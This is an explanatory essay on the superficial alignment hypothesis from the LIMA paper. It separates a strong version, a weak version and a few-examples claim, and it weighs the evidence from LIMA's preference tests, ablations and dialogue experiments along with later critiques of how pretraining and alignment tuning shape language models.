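# The superficial alignment hypothesis: its strong and weak versions, and which one the evidence supports

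## What do pretraining and alignment tuning each do to a language model?

The superficial alignment hypothesis is about where large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get their knowledge and abilities. Developers train these models in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. During alignment tuning, which many papers call post-training, developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the hypothesis in *LIMA* after turning a pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 examples, and researchers have argued ever since about how much alignment tuning adds.

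*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) uses "alignment tuning" to mean making a model "more assistant-like", so that it follows instructions and suits human preferences, which includes refusing harmful requests. In this debate, "alignment" does not cover the larger AI safety question of whether powerful systems will pursue the aims their makers intend.

### Tokens and decoding

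A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", it might give "Paris" a probability of 0.8 and spread the remaining 0.2 over thousands of other tokens. To produce a response, the software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the response ends.

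A decoding method is a rule for picking the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same response each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it draws less probable tokens. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while 0.7 changes them to roughly 0.88 and 0.12. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many researchers also exclude the least probable tokens. Zhou, Liu and colleagues used nucleus sampling at a temperature of 0.7, drawing only from the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the probability.

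These settings affect what a test can reveal about a model. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, scored a model both on a single greedy answer to each problem and on whether any of 100 sampled answers was correct. A model can get the single answer wrong and still produce a correct solution among the samples. As tuning continued on the same problems, the single-answer score kept improving, but the 100-sample score peaked within the first few passes through the data and then fell sharply as the model's answers became less varied.

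### Pretraining and the base model

In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in real text. The penalty for each prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the total penalty. In *Lecture 1* of his course on tuning, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has tuned many openly released models, says that pretraining typically uses between 5 and more than 50 trillion tokens, which laboratories filter from 10 to 20 times as much raw data. He credits this stage with the model's knowledge of the world, its fluency and its broad abilities.

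Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to treat a question as a request for an answer. Lin and colleagues note that when asked a question, a base model may repeat it, make up further questions, add background, or give a rambling or unhelpful answer. Each of these could plausibly follow a question on a web page.

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares how a base model and a tuned model respond to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, then drifted into fragments about an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, replied in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Both models produced the right name, so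 the base model did not lack the knowledge, at least on this question, though this is only one example and an easy one. Lambert adds that newer base models give more useful responses because developers now use better mixtures of data late in pretraining.

### The kinds of alignment tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is further training on example prompts paired with the desired responses. It has the same training objective as pretraining and only the data differ, so the model learns, token by token, to write text like the examples. According to Lambert, this stage teaches the question-and-answer format and prepares the model to follow instructions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe many others copied, used about 10,000 examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million two years later.

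Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs, according to a score. When the score comes from human preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns from these choices to give each response a score $r$, where the probability that response A is preferred to response B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. A response that scores one point higher therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model, which has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Training also penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point, so some of the similarity between the model before and after RLHF is by design. Unlike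 supervised fine-tuning, RLHF judges whole responses and shows the model what to avoid. However, the reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model optimized against it for too long can become long-winded or flattering. Direct preference optimization, a related method that takes less compute and needs no separate reward model, was the dominant choice for open models in 2024.

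The third kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. If the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, the program returns 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. If the prompt asks for code, the program runs the code on known inputs and checks the outputs. Lambert describes a training loop that samples several answers to each question, updates the weights to make the correct ones more likely, and returns to the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Supervised fine-tuning usually makes only one or two passes over its data. The reward does not depend on style, and it does not show the model how to reach the answer.

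By 2025 this last kind had become the leading method. Willison (2025) quotes a review of that year by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called it "the de facto new major stage" of training. Lambert's lecture gives a similar timeline, with supervised fine-tuning in 2023, direct preference optimization in 2024, verifiable rewards in 2025, and in 2026 training for agents, meaning models that work through many steps and use tools. The older methods are still used. Lambert notes that reasoning models still go through a good deal of RLHF, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that application papers shifted clearly from 2023 to 2025 towards pipelines that combine supervised and reinforcement learning.

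The Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, about 5% of the 2.8 million it spent pretraining the base model. Lambert expects this share to keep growing. The reinforcement learning run for Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and the model's scores were still rising when the team stopped it. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues wrote in 2023, "alignment" meant supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The later disagreement is partly about whether their hypothesis should also cover this kind of reinforcement learning, which was rare at the time.

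### In-context learning

Prompting can also change a model's behaviour, without any training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI researchers gave GPT-3 a task by putting worked examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt and letting the model continue the pattern. They called this few-shot learning; with one example it is one-shot, and with only an instruction it is zero-shot. The weights do not change, and the effect lasts only while the prompt is present. Why this works is still largely unknown. One proposal is that the examples act like a small, temporary round of tuning. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a simplified piece of the standard architecture, processing a prompt with examples is mathematically equivalent to processing it without them but with slightly altered weights.

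In-context learning can test which abilities a base model already has. If three examples in a prompt are enough to elicit a behaviour from a base model, then tuning was not needed to create the ability. But a prompt can also supply information, so success with a prompt that demonstrates a tone of voice is much better evidence about the base model than success with one that explains how to solve the problem.

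### How researchers score the results

Three measures recur in the experiments on the hypothesis. They can give quite different impressions of the same model.

The first is the win rate, the probability that judges prefer one model's response to another's. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), human labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter tuned model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples in its prompt 71% of the time, so prompting alone closed part of the gap. Win rates also depend on how a paper treats ties, since counting "preferred or equal" can give a higher rate than counting only "preferred".

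Human judges are expensive, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that win rates from model judges closely matched those from humans. Zhou, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, while crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time. However, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compared model judges with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and found that the raw model judgments were biased and could rank models in the wrong order. A model-judged win rate is therefore decent evidence of a large gap between models but poor evidence of a small one. Preferences pose another problem for this debate because they reflect everything a reader might like about an answer, so a model can win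 on tone and layout without having more knowledge than its opponent.

GSM8K avoids that problem by having right answers. It is a set of school mathematics problems built by Cobbe and colleagues, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve all of them. The score is the share of problems with the correct final number, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning counts. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that under 2% of the problems contain serious errors, and one of the three they printed as examples seems to be among them. In that problem, six people share 36 sodas; three drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. That leaves 14, but the official solution mistakenly adds 3 to the total drunk and gets 11.

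In the same paper, a 6-billion-parameter model solved 20.6% of the problems when tuned to write out its working before the answer, but only 5.2% when tuned to give the answer straight away. Writing out the steps looks like a matter of format, yet it roughly quadrupled a score that people usually treat as a measure of skill. Format and skill are therefore not as separate as the hypothesis requires.

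IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions. A different group, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), introduced it in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They collected 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words" or a ban on commas, and put them into 541 prompts. GPT-4 obeyed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts, and 83.6% of the instructions counted separately. These figures use strict scoring. A looser version ignores bold type or an opening pleasantry, but it wrongly passes some responses. The program doesn't check the quality of the content, so nonsense can satisfy a length requirement if there is enough of it. It is open to argument whether obeying an arbitrary rule on demand is a format or an ability, so IFEval scores can be used to support either side.

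### The hypothesis in one sentence

The superficial alignment hypothesis has two parts. The first is that a language model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. The second is that alignment tuning teaches it which formats to use when it responds to people.

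## What do the strong and weak versions claim, and does one imply the other?

The LIMA paper words the idea in four ways, which do not all make the same claim. In the abstract, Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn "almost all knowledge" during pretraining and need only limited tuning data to produce good output. That conclusion leaves out both skills and format, although earlier in the abstract they say that LIMA learned "specific response formats" from a handful of examples.

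"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" says in its introduction that alignment "can be a simple process" in which the model learns a style or format that exposes what it acquired in pretraining. This is weaker than claiming that alignment is simple, because one simple procedure that works is enough to show it. To show that alignment is simple, researchers would also have to rule out that more elaborate procedures, such as a month of reinforcement learning, teach the model anything more. LIMA is one model tuned in one way, so it could only support the weaker claim.

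Zhou and colleagues define the hypothesis in the paper's next section, this time without the qualifier "can be". The definition has the two parts already described, and either could be true without the other. The first is that a model gets its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely" from pretraining. The second is that tuning teaches it a "subdistribution of formats".

Zhou and colleagues then derive the corollary that if the hypothesis is correct, "and alignment is largely about learning style", one could "sufficiently tune" a pretrained model with "a rather small set of examples". The definition already seems to include the condition about style, so perhaps they repeat it only for emphasis. But the corollary needs this condition, because if tuning also had to teach the model something difficult, a small set of examples might not be enough, however much the model had learned in pretraining.

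I.e. there are three claims here, and it helps to name them:

- **Strong version:** nearly all of a model's knowledge and skill come from pretraining.
- **Weak version:** alignment tuning mainly teaches response format and style.
- **Few-examples claim:** a rather small set of examples is enough to tune a pretrained model.

The labels "strong" and "weak" are not standard. Zhou and colleagues don't use them, and neither does Lambert, one of their main critics. In neighbouring work, the words usually describe models. *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), for example, is about weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable model supervises the training of a more capable one. It explains the good results of such training by supposing that the stronger model already knows much that its supervisor does not, which is close to the strong version of the hypothesis. The labels can also mislead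 because the strong version of the hypothesis does not imply the weak one, as it normally would in philosophy and mathematics.

### Shares of different totals

The strong version is about a share of everything the model knows and can do. The weak version is about a share of what tuning changes. Suppose that we could count these things, and let $K$ be the number of facts and skills the model learned in pretraining and $N$ the number of new ones it learned in tuning. Tuning can also change the format of responses, in $F$ ways, and change when and how reliably the model uses what it already knows, in $U$ ways. The two shares are then

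$$\text{strong} = \frac{K}{K+N}, \qquad \text{weak} = \frac{F}{F+U+N}.$$

$K$ appears only in the strong share, and $F$ and $U$ appear only in the weak share. Suppose a model has a million facts and skills from pretraining, and tuning adds 900 new skills and 100 changes of format. Pretraining then accounts for 99.9% of what the model knows and can do, but changes of format are only 10% of what tuning did, so the strong version is true of this model and the weak version is false.

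The weak version doesn't imply the strong one either, as an example unlike any real chatbot shows. If the base model had only 100 facts and skills, and tuning added 1,000 more along with 9,000 changes of format, format would make up 90% of the changes, but pretraining would have supplied only 9% of the knowledge and skill.

People do infer one from the other. *OpenScholar* (2024), a paper on a system that answers scientific questions from the literature, includes a sample question whose writer reasons that if a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "entirely" during pretraining, then alignment techniques mostly teach it how to elicit desirable outputs. The hypothesis's wording is "almost entirely," and the argument depends on dropping "almost." If $N$ is exactly zero, tuning adds no knowledge or skill, so it can only change how the model uses what it has. But if $N$ is merely small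 next to $K$, adding knowledge and skill could still be most of what tuning does.

Even if $N$ were zero, we could conclude only that tuning elicits abilities, meaning it makes a model reliably use abilities it already has, and not that tuning only changes format. Teaching a model to check its arithmetic before answering could be pure elicitation, but few people would call it style. The strong version implies the weak one only if we also assume that tuning adds very little new knowledge or skill compared with the changes it makes to format, and that it does little to change when the model uses its existing skills.

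### Is the strong version trivially true?

Almost all of a tuned model's training data comes from pretraining. LIMA's tuning set had about 750,000 tokens. If its base model had seen one trillion tokens, pretraining would have supplied over a million tokens for each token of tuning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Developers used terabytes of data to pretrain the models in that study, while a few megabytes of information were enough to adapt them to high performance on tasks such as school mathematics and instruction following.

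Web text is very repetitive, and a thousand careful examples could contain something rare or absent in it. But the gap in volume is so large that tuning data would need to be hundreds of thousands of times richer per token to contribute as many facts as web text does. The argument is weaker for skills, because nobody has a unit for counting them.

It is also weaker for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training text, so compute is a better measure there. The 5% figure for DeepSeek R1 leaves pretraining with about 95% of total compute, which most people would accept as "almost entirely", but that share is changing. Lambert thinks the view that tuning only draws out what the base model has probably holds only for lighter tuning recipes, not for the compute-intensive ones used for frontier models.

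The strong version, read as a claim about how much of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, is probably true of most models to date but doesn't tell us much. Zhou and colleagues seem to have meant more than this, since they also present LIMA's results as evidence of pretraining's "relative importance" over large-scale tuning. But even if pretraining supplies nearly everything a model knows, tuning might determine whether anyone can use that knowledge.

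### When is a skill already in the base model?

The strong version can be read more strictly, as the claim that every skill of the tuned model was already in the base model. A single new skill would refute this claim, but "already in the base model" is hard to define.

A base model doesn't already have a capability just because it gives the right response some probability. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that language models assign nonzero probability to a vast range of token sequences, so this test is too easy to pass. If a correct solution is 200 tokens long and the base model gives each token in it a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole solution is $0.5^{200}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, and the model will never produce it in practice.

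Li and Liu ask what a model can produce in practice with limited sampling, search and computation. They call this set of behaviours the model's accessible support. Tuning counts as elicitation if it makes behaviours in the set more likely, and as capability creation if it enlarges the set.

The answer then depends on how many attempts the model gets. If it solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but 100 attempts include a success 63% of the time. With $p$ at 0.01%, 100 attempts include a success only 1% of the time, and reaching 63% takes 10,000. Two researchers could therefore test the same base model, one with 100 samples and the other with 10,000, and disagree about whether it has the skill. Li and Liu accept this and hold that what a model can reach is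 always relative to a decoding method, a scoring method and a compute budget.

Allowing very many samples causes the opposite problem. A model that guesses at random on a four-option multiple-choice question has a 99.7% chance of choosing the right answer at least once in 20 tries. Repeated sampling is therefore good evidence of a skill only when a lucky guess is unlikely or someone checks the reasoning as well as the final answer.

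In practice, many people settle the matter by assumption. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an earlier essay on his blog Interconnects, Lambert writes that the hardest part is knowing when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model encountered it in pretraining. That may be a sensible default given how much text these models are trained on, but anyone who adopts it will take any experimental result as confirming the strong version.

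### Three cases where the claims come apart

**Tuning teaches the model when to use a skill it already has.** Imagine a base model that knows two ways to answer word problems. It guesses a number 99% of the time and works through the steps 1% of the time, and only working through the steps gives the right answer. Li and Liu show that for reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the ideal result of training is

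$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} \, e^{(R_a - R_b)/\beta},$$

where $p_0$ is the base model's probability for a response, $q$ is the tuned model's, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the correct method earns one more point of reward and $\beta$ is 0.2, training multiplies its odds by $e^5$, or about 148. Its probability goes from 1% to 60%.

On a benchmark this would look like a huge gain in ability, and Li and Liu warn that this kind of change is especially easy to mistake for a new capability. But the model could already do it in one attempt out of a hundred, so the example doesn't refute the strong version, even on the demanding reading. The weak version fails because tuning changed the method and, with it, whether the answer was right. A defender could reply that writing out the steps is a choice of format, but then "format" would have to cover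 anything the base model does occasionally.

Lambert holds something close to this position. He compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which limits how much the team can improve the car over a season. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers redid the tuning and left most of the pretraining alone. He thinks tuning extracts the base model's potential, but that its effect is "far from 'superficial'". In the Interconnects essay he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis another name for his own theory and then, a few paragraphs later, says that it is wrong. These statements are compatible because he accepts something like the strong version, at least for lighter recipes, and rejects the weak one.

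Tuning could change mostly style and still add a decisive skill. Suppose that tuning changes 40 tokens in a 500-token answer to a maths problem. Of these, 38 affect only tone or layout, and the other two carry a digit correctly, which the base model never does, however often we sample it. By count, 95% of the changes are stylistic, so the weak version is true. The demanding reading of the strong version is false because carrying the digit is a new skill. The looser reading, which concerns the share of the model's abilities that comes from pretraining, is still true because one skill is tiny next to everything the model learned there.

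The weak version is true here only because we counted tokens. If we asked instead how much of the improvement in correct answers came from changes of style, the answer would be none. The definition says "mainly" without giving a unit of measurement, so a count of changed words and a maths benchmark can support opposite conclusions and both be correct.

Li and Liu describe how a skill like this could be out of reach for the base model. Long reasoning and tasks with many tool calls, for example, can require the model to get through a series of unlikely intermediate steps before it succeeds. Rewarding only good final answers does little if the model never produces one. Li and Liu think training has to change how the model generates its attempts, for example by adding search, rewards for useful intermediate steps, or tools.

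A few examples might be enough because the model learns quickly. A strong chess player can learn the rules of a chess variant in ten minutes because they already know a lot about chess, but the rules are still new to them. Similarly, 30 examples might teach a base model a procedure that it could not carry out before. The few-examples claim would then be true for that task, but the small number of examples would not show whether the skill came from pretraining or whether tuning mainly teaches style.

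Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues to LIMA's training set, and the model became much better at conversation. They took this as evidence that pretraining had already taught the model such capabilities, which limited supervision could then "invoke". The model could already hold a conversation to some extent before it saw any dialogues, which is a good reason to think so. But the same improvement would appear if the model had learned quickly from the 30 dialogues.

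In a smaller trial, the model could write a structured marketing plan after training on six added examples with strict requirements on structure, although the training data contained no such plans. This is impressive generalization, but again we would expect it both from a fast learner and from a model that already had the skill. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test the base model for the skill before this training, using many samples.

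### What follows if a few examples are not enough?

The argument for the few-examples claim has three premises: the strong version, the weak version, and the assumption that a model needs only a few examples to learn a style. Zhou and colleagues leave the third unstated. If the few-examples claim is false, at least one premise is false, but we don't know which.

Critics have tended to target the strong version. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that a handful of examples gave models the right style for mathematics, but that scores kept improving significantly with more. It concluded that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues, Lambert and Raghavendra's team both read the hypothesis as implying that a model's score should level off very quickly on a task for which it already has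 the knowledge and capabilities.

The strong version alone doesn't imply that a few examples are enough. A model could have every skill a task requires and still need many examples before it uses them reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues' result is a real problem for the few-examples claim in mathematics, and a fairly serious one for the weak version, because learning a style should not take that many examples. It is much weaker evidence about where the skills came from.

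The word "sufficiently" is also ambiguous, since LIMA's examples might be enough to produce a pleasant assistant but not a top score in mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues address this by including the target score in their formal definition.

### The undefined terms

Vergara-Browne and colleagues rightly point out that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" lack precise definitions. The conclusion about the hypothesis depends on how each term is defined.

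"Knowledge" of a fact could mean that a model can complete a sentence about it correctly, answer a direct question about it, or combine it with other facts to reach a conclusion. A base model might pass the easiest of these tests and fail the hardest. If it passes the hardest after tuning, whether tuning taught it any knowledge depends on which test defines knowledge. The term "capabilities" has the problem with sampling budgets described above.

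"Format" is the most troublesome. Zhou and colleagues write "style or format" in the introduction, "subdistribution of formats" in the definition and just "style" in the corollary. One way to make the phrase exact is to treat a base model as a mixture of the formats in its training text, such as forum threads, encyclopedia articles and exam solutions:

$$p(\text{text}) = \sum_f w_f \, p(\text{text} \mid f).$$

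Here $w_f$ is how often the model writes in format $f$. On a strict reading of the definition, tuning changes only these weights, not what the model would write within each format. One could test this by getting the base model to write in the assistant's format and comparing its answers with the tuned model's. Zhou and colleagues do not spell out this reading, however. It also has the awkward consequence that a large gain in maths score would count as superficial if tuning achieved it by selecting worked solutions, since they are a format too.

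The training data for "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" show how hard it is to separate format from skill. Many of the answers were written to begin by acknowledging the question, and in preliminary experiments this consistent format generally improved the model's performance. The paper suggests that the format may have helped the model form a chain of thought, i.e. reason in steps. The data also include 13 prompts with some degree of toxicity or malevolence, with answers that refuse in part or in full. Refusing appropriately takes judgement about which requests to refuse, as well as a format for the refusal.

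"Almost entirely" has no number attached, so 90% and 99.99% both seem to qualify. The boundary of pretraining is also uncertain. Lambert counts "mid-training", a late phase in which developers feed the model higher-quality data, as a post-training technique. Someone who counts it as pretraining will credit pretraining with more of the model's skills, even if they agree with Lambert about what happened during training.

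The table below lists the results we should expect if each claim is true and those that would count against it. The sampling budget, the target score and the meaning of "format" have to be fixed before the experiment, or almost any result can be made to fit.

| Claim | Expected result if true | Result that would refute it | Result that would not refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong version, as a share | Suitable prompts or repeated sampling bring out nearly all of the tuned model's facts and skills from the base model | A large part of those facts and skills stays out of the base model's reach, even on a generous budget | One new skill, or a big rise in a single benchmark score |
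| Strong version, demanding reading | The base model succeeds at least occasionally on every kind of task that the tuned model can do | One skill that the tuned model shows reliably and the base model never shows within the budget | A skill that goes from 1% to 60% reliability |
| Weak version | Most differences between the two models' responses concern tone and layout, and scores for correctness are close once both use the same format | Large gains in correctness that remain when both models use the same format | One new skill among many changes of style, if we count changes |
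| Few-examples claim | Scores level off after roughly a thousand examples | Scores that keep rising well beyond that, on tasks the claim is meant to cover | Evidence that the few examples taught the model something new |

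## What did the LIMA experiment show, and for which version?

To test their hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues took LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, and tuned it on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. They used supervised fine-tuning without reinforcement learning. They then asked people to compare the resulting assistant, LIMA, with five others. This experiment measured how much people liked the answers, and did not directly measure what the model knew or when it had learned it.

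### The 1,000 examples

The researchers wanted the prompts to vary but the answers to all sound like the same helpful assistant. They took 750 examples from websites: 400 from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), 200 from the how-to site wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum where people write stories from a given premise. They wrote another 200 themselves. The last 50 came from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks, and they lightly edited some of these to match their own style.

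WikiHow supplied a fifth of LIMA's fine-tuning examples but more than half of the answer text, because its answers averaged 1,811 tokens, compared with about 525 for the Stack Exchange answers and 334 for the researchers' own.

Much of the selection was about style. Zhou and colleagues kept only the top Stack Exchange answer to each question, and only if users had scored it at least 10. But they also removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person, or dependent on other answers. They replaced the usual "This article..." at the start of wikiHow pages with "The following answer...". A "high-quality" example in this dataset is therefore partly one that sounds like an assistant, which affects how we should read their later result about quality.

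Training ran for 15 passes over the data, but the researchers picked the final model by hand from between the fifth and tenth, using 50 development prompts. They did this because the usual automatic check was misleading. As training went on, LIMA became worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it had not seen, while ChatGPT rated LIMA's own answers as better. The ratings therefore did not track how well the model could predict good answers written by people.

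### The preference results

The test set had 300 prompts. A second group of the paper's authors wrote 230 of them, and the other 70 came from Reddit. Zhou and colleagues admit that the two groups had significant contact beforehand, which left some shared assumptions in the data. Each model answered each prompt once. Crowd workers then saw two answers side by side and chose the better one, or said that neither was significantly better. GPT-4, given the same instructions, produced similar results and chose LIMA's answer over its own 19% of the time.

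LIMA's responses were equal to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Google's Bard's in 58%, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. These were the versions available in April 2023. *MetaAI: less is less for alignment*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, lists wins and losses separately, and the table below uses its figures. The last column is the critic's estimate of how often people would choose LIMA if ties weren't allowed. It assumes that strength of preference follows a bell curve and that people call a tie when their preference is weak.

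| LIMA against | LIMA better | Neither significantly better | Other model better | LIMA equal or better | Estimated preference for LIMA without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% | 29% |

By the same count, GPT-4's responses were equal or preferred to LIMA's in 82% of cases. LIMA won more often than it lost against only two of the five models, Alpaca and DaVinci003. Its lead over Alpaca is much too large to be due to chance, but its nine-point lead over DaVinci003 is not very secure. If each prompt counts as one independent judgement, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 8% of the time.

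Still, this was an impressive result for 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues point out that the companies behind the stronger models had tuned them heavily, possibly on millions of real user prompts. The result is decent evidence for the few-examples claim if "sufficiently" tuned means "good enough that people often like the answers".

### The one comparison on the same base model

Alpaca 65B is the only comparison model that shares LIMA's base model. Zhou and colleagues made it by tuning LLaMA 65B on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. The other four differ from LIMA in both pretraining and tuning, so either or both could explain a win or a loss. For example, LIMA may have beaten DaVinci003 because 1,000 good examples are as useful as RLHF, or because LLaMA 65B was the better base model.

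The Alpaca comparison holds pretraining fixed and shows that fine-tuning on 52 times as many examples can produce a less popular assistant. But Alpaca's examples were also generated automatically, and its answers are much shorter than LIMA's, so length could also explain why LIMA won.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024), tested that explanation by tuning models on the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from standard tuning datasets. With GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as judges, these models consistently beat models tuned on LIMA's carefully chosen data. The long examples were not especially good by other standards. According to the paper's appendix, the longest Alpaca examples barely overlapped with those GPT-3.5 Turbo had scored highest for quality. The result supports the few-examples claim, since 1,000 examples were again enough to do well, but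 it suggests that the care Zhou and colleagues took mattered less than they thought.

Judges may also simply like long answers. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and model judges across many languages, found a slight bias toward longer answers in both. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer, model judges picked it about 60% of the time, and humans were slightly more biased. LIMA won 67% of its comparisons with Alpaca, excluding ties, so a bias of that size could explain a good part of the win but probably not all of it. Longer answers may also be more useful, in which case preferring them isn't a bias.

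### Ablations on a smaller model

Zhou and colleagues then ran ablations, changing one property of the data at a time to find what made it work. They used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model because repeatedly tuning the 65B model would have cost far more. For each version, they sampled five responses to every test prompt and asked ChatGPT to grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6.

Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, which have diverse questions, gave significantly higher scores than training on 2,000 wikiHow examples, where every prompt is a "how to" question. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sites also differ in other ways.

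LIMA tested the effect of data quality by comparing filtered and unfiltered Stack Exchange data. The model trained on filtered data scored half a point higher. But the filters removed short answers and first-person answers as well as unpopular ones, so the gain could have come from better content or from a more suitable style.

Increasing the filtered Stack Exchange data up to 16-fold did not improve the score. This is the paper's most direct evidence for the few-examples claim, and fairly strong evidence that more data of the same kind has little effect on this particular score.

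The problem is the scale ChatGPT used to score the answers. Its instructions define a 4 as a clear, complete and detailed answer, and reserve a 6 for answers that are also easy to follow because they use "headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". A 5 is an insightful answer with poor organization. None of the six definitions mentions correctness, although ChatGPT may have taken it into account anyway. If tuning had kept reducing the model's mistakes after its layout was already good, the scores could easily have failed to show it. We would therefore expect the plateau if the weak version is true, but also if tuning teaches several things and the scores mostly reflect one of them.

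The plateau also appeared in a small model trained on examples from a single website. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the benefits of tuning depend on the diversity of the examples as well as their number, so a larger and more varied dataset might have kept helping. They also found that the 7B model was more stable with at least 2,000 examples than with 1,000, so how many examples count as "few" depends on the model.

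### Unfamiliar tasks, conversation and safety

The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's answers by hand. Six failed to meet the requirements of the prompt, 19 passed and 25 were excellent. For 43 of the 50, the training data contained an example in a related format, such as advice or a letter. The researchers combined the other seven answers with 13 from additional unfamiliar tasks. Of these 20 answers, 4 failed, 7 passed and 9 were excellent. These rates are similar to those for the original 50, though 20 answers is a small sample.

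One of the unfamiliar tasks was a stand-up routine in the style of George Carlin, mocking the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. LIMA's routine complains about rising rates, the chief executive's pay and the company's attitude to solar panels. The 1,000 examples of wikiHow articles, short stories and forum answers are unlikely to have taught the model all this, so it almost certainly learned it in pretraining. I think answers like this one are the paper's best evidence for the strong version, but Zhou and colleagues hardly use them.

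The dialogue test was the cleanest experiment in the paper. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations with several turns. In ten live conversations, the model failed in 15 of 42 turns, and in six of the ten it lost track of the instructions within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then tuned a new copy of LLaMA 65B on the same examples plus 30 dialogues, ten they wrote and 20 they adapted from Stack Exchange comments. This version failed in 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Since only the 30 dialogues differed, they very probably caused the improvement. The test supports the claim that a few examples are enough for conversation, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the skill quickly or already had it.

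A conversation with the version without dialogue training also shows why fluent answers are a poor measure of knowledge. LIMA first said that it would travel back in time to see Neil Armstrong take the first step on the Moon. When later asked to rewrite this as an essay, it contradicted its earlier, correct statement by having Buzz Aldrin step out before Armstrong. A judge looking mainly for a well-written essay might not notice the error.

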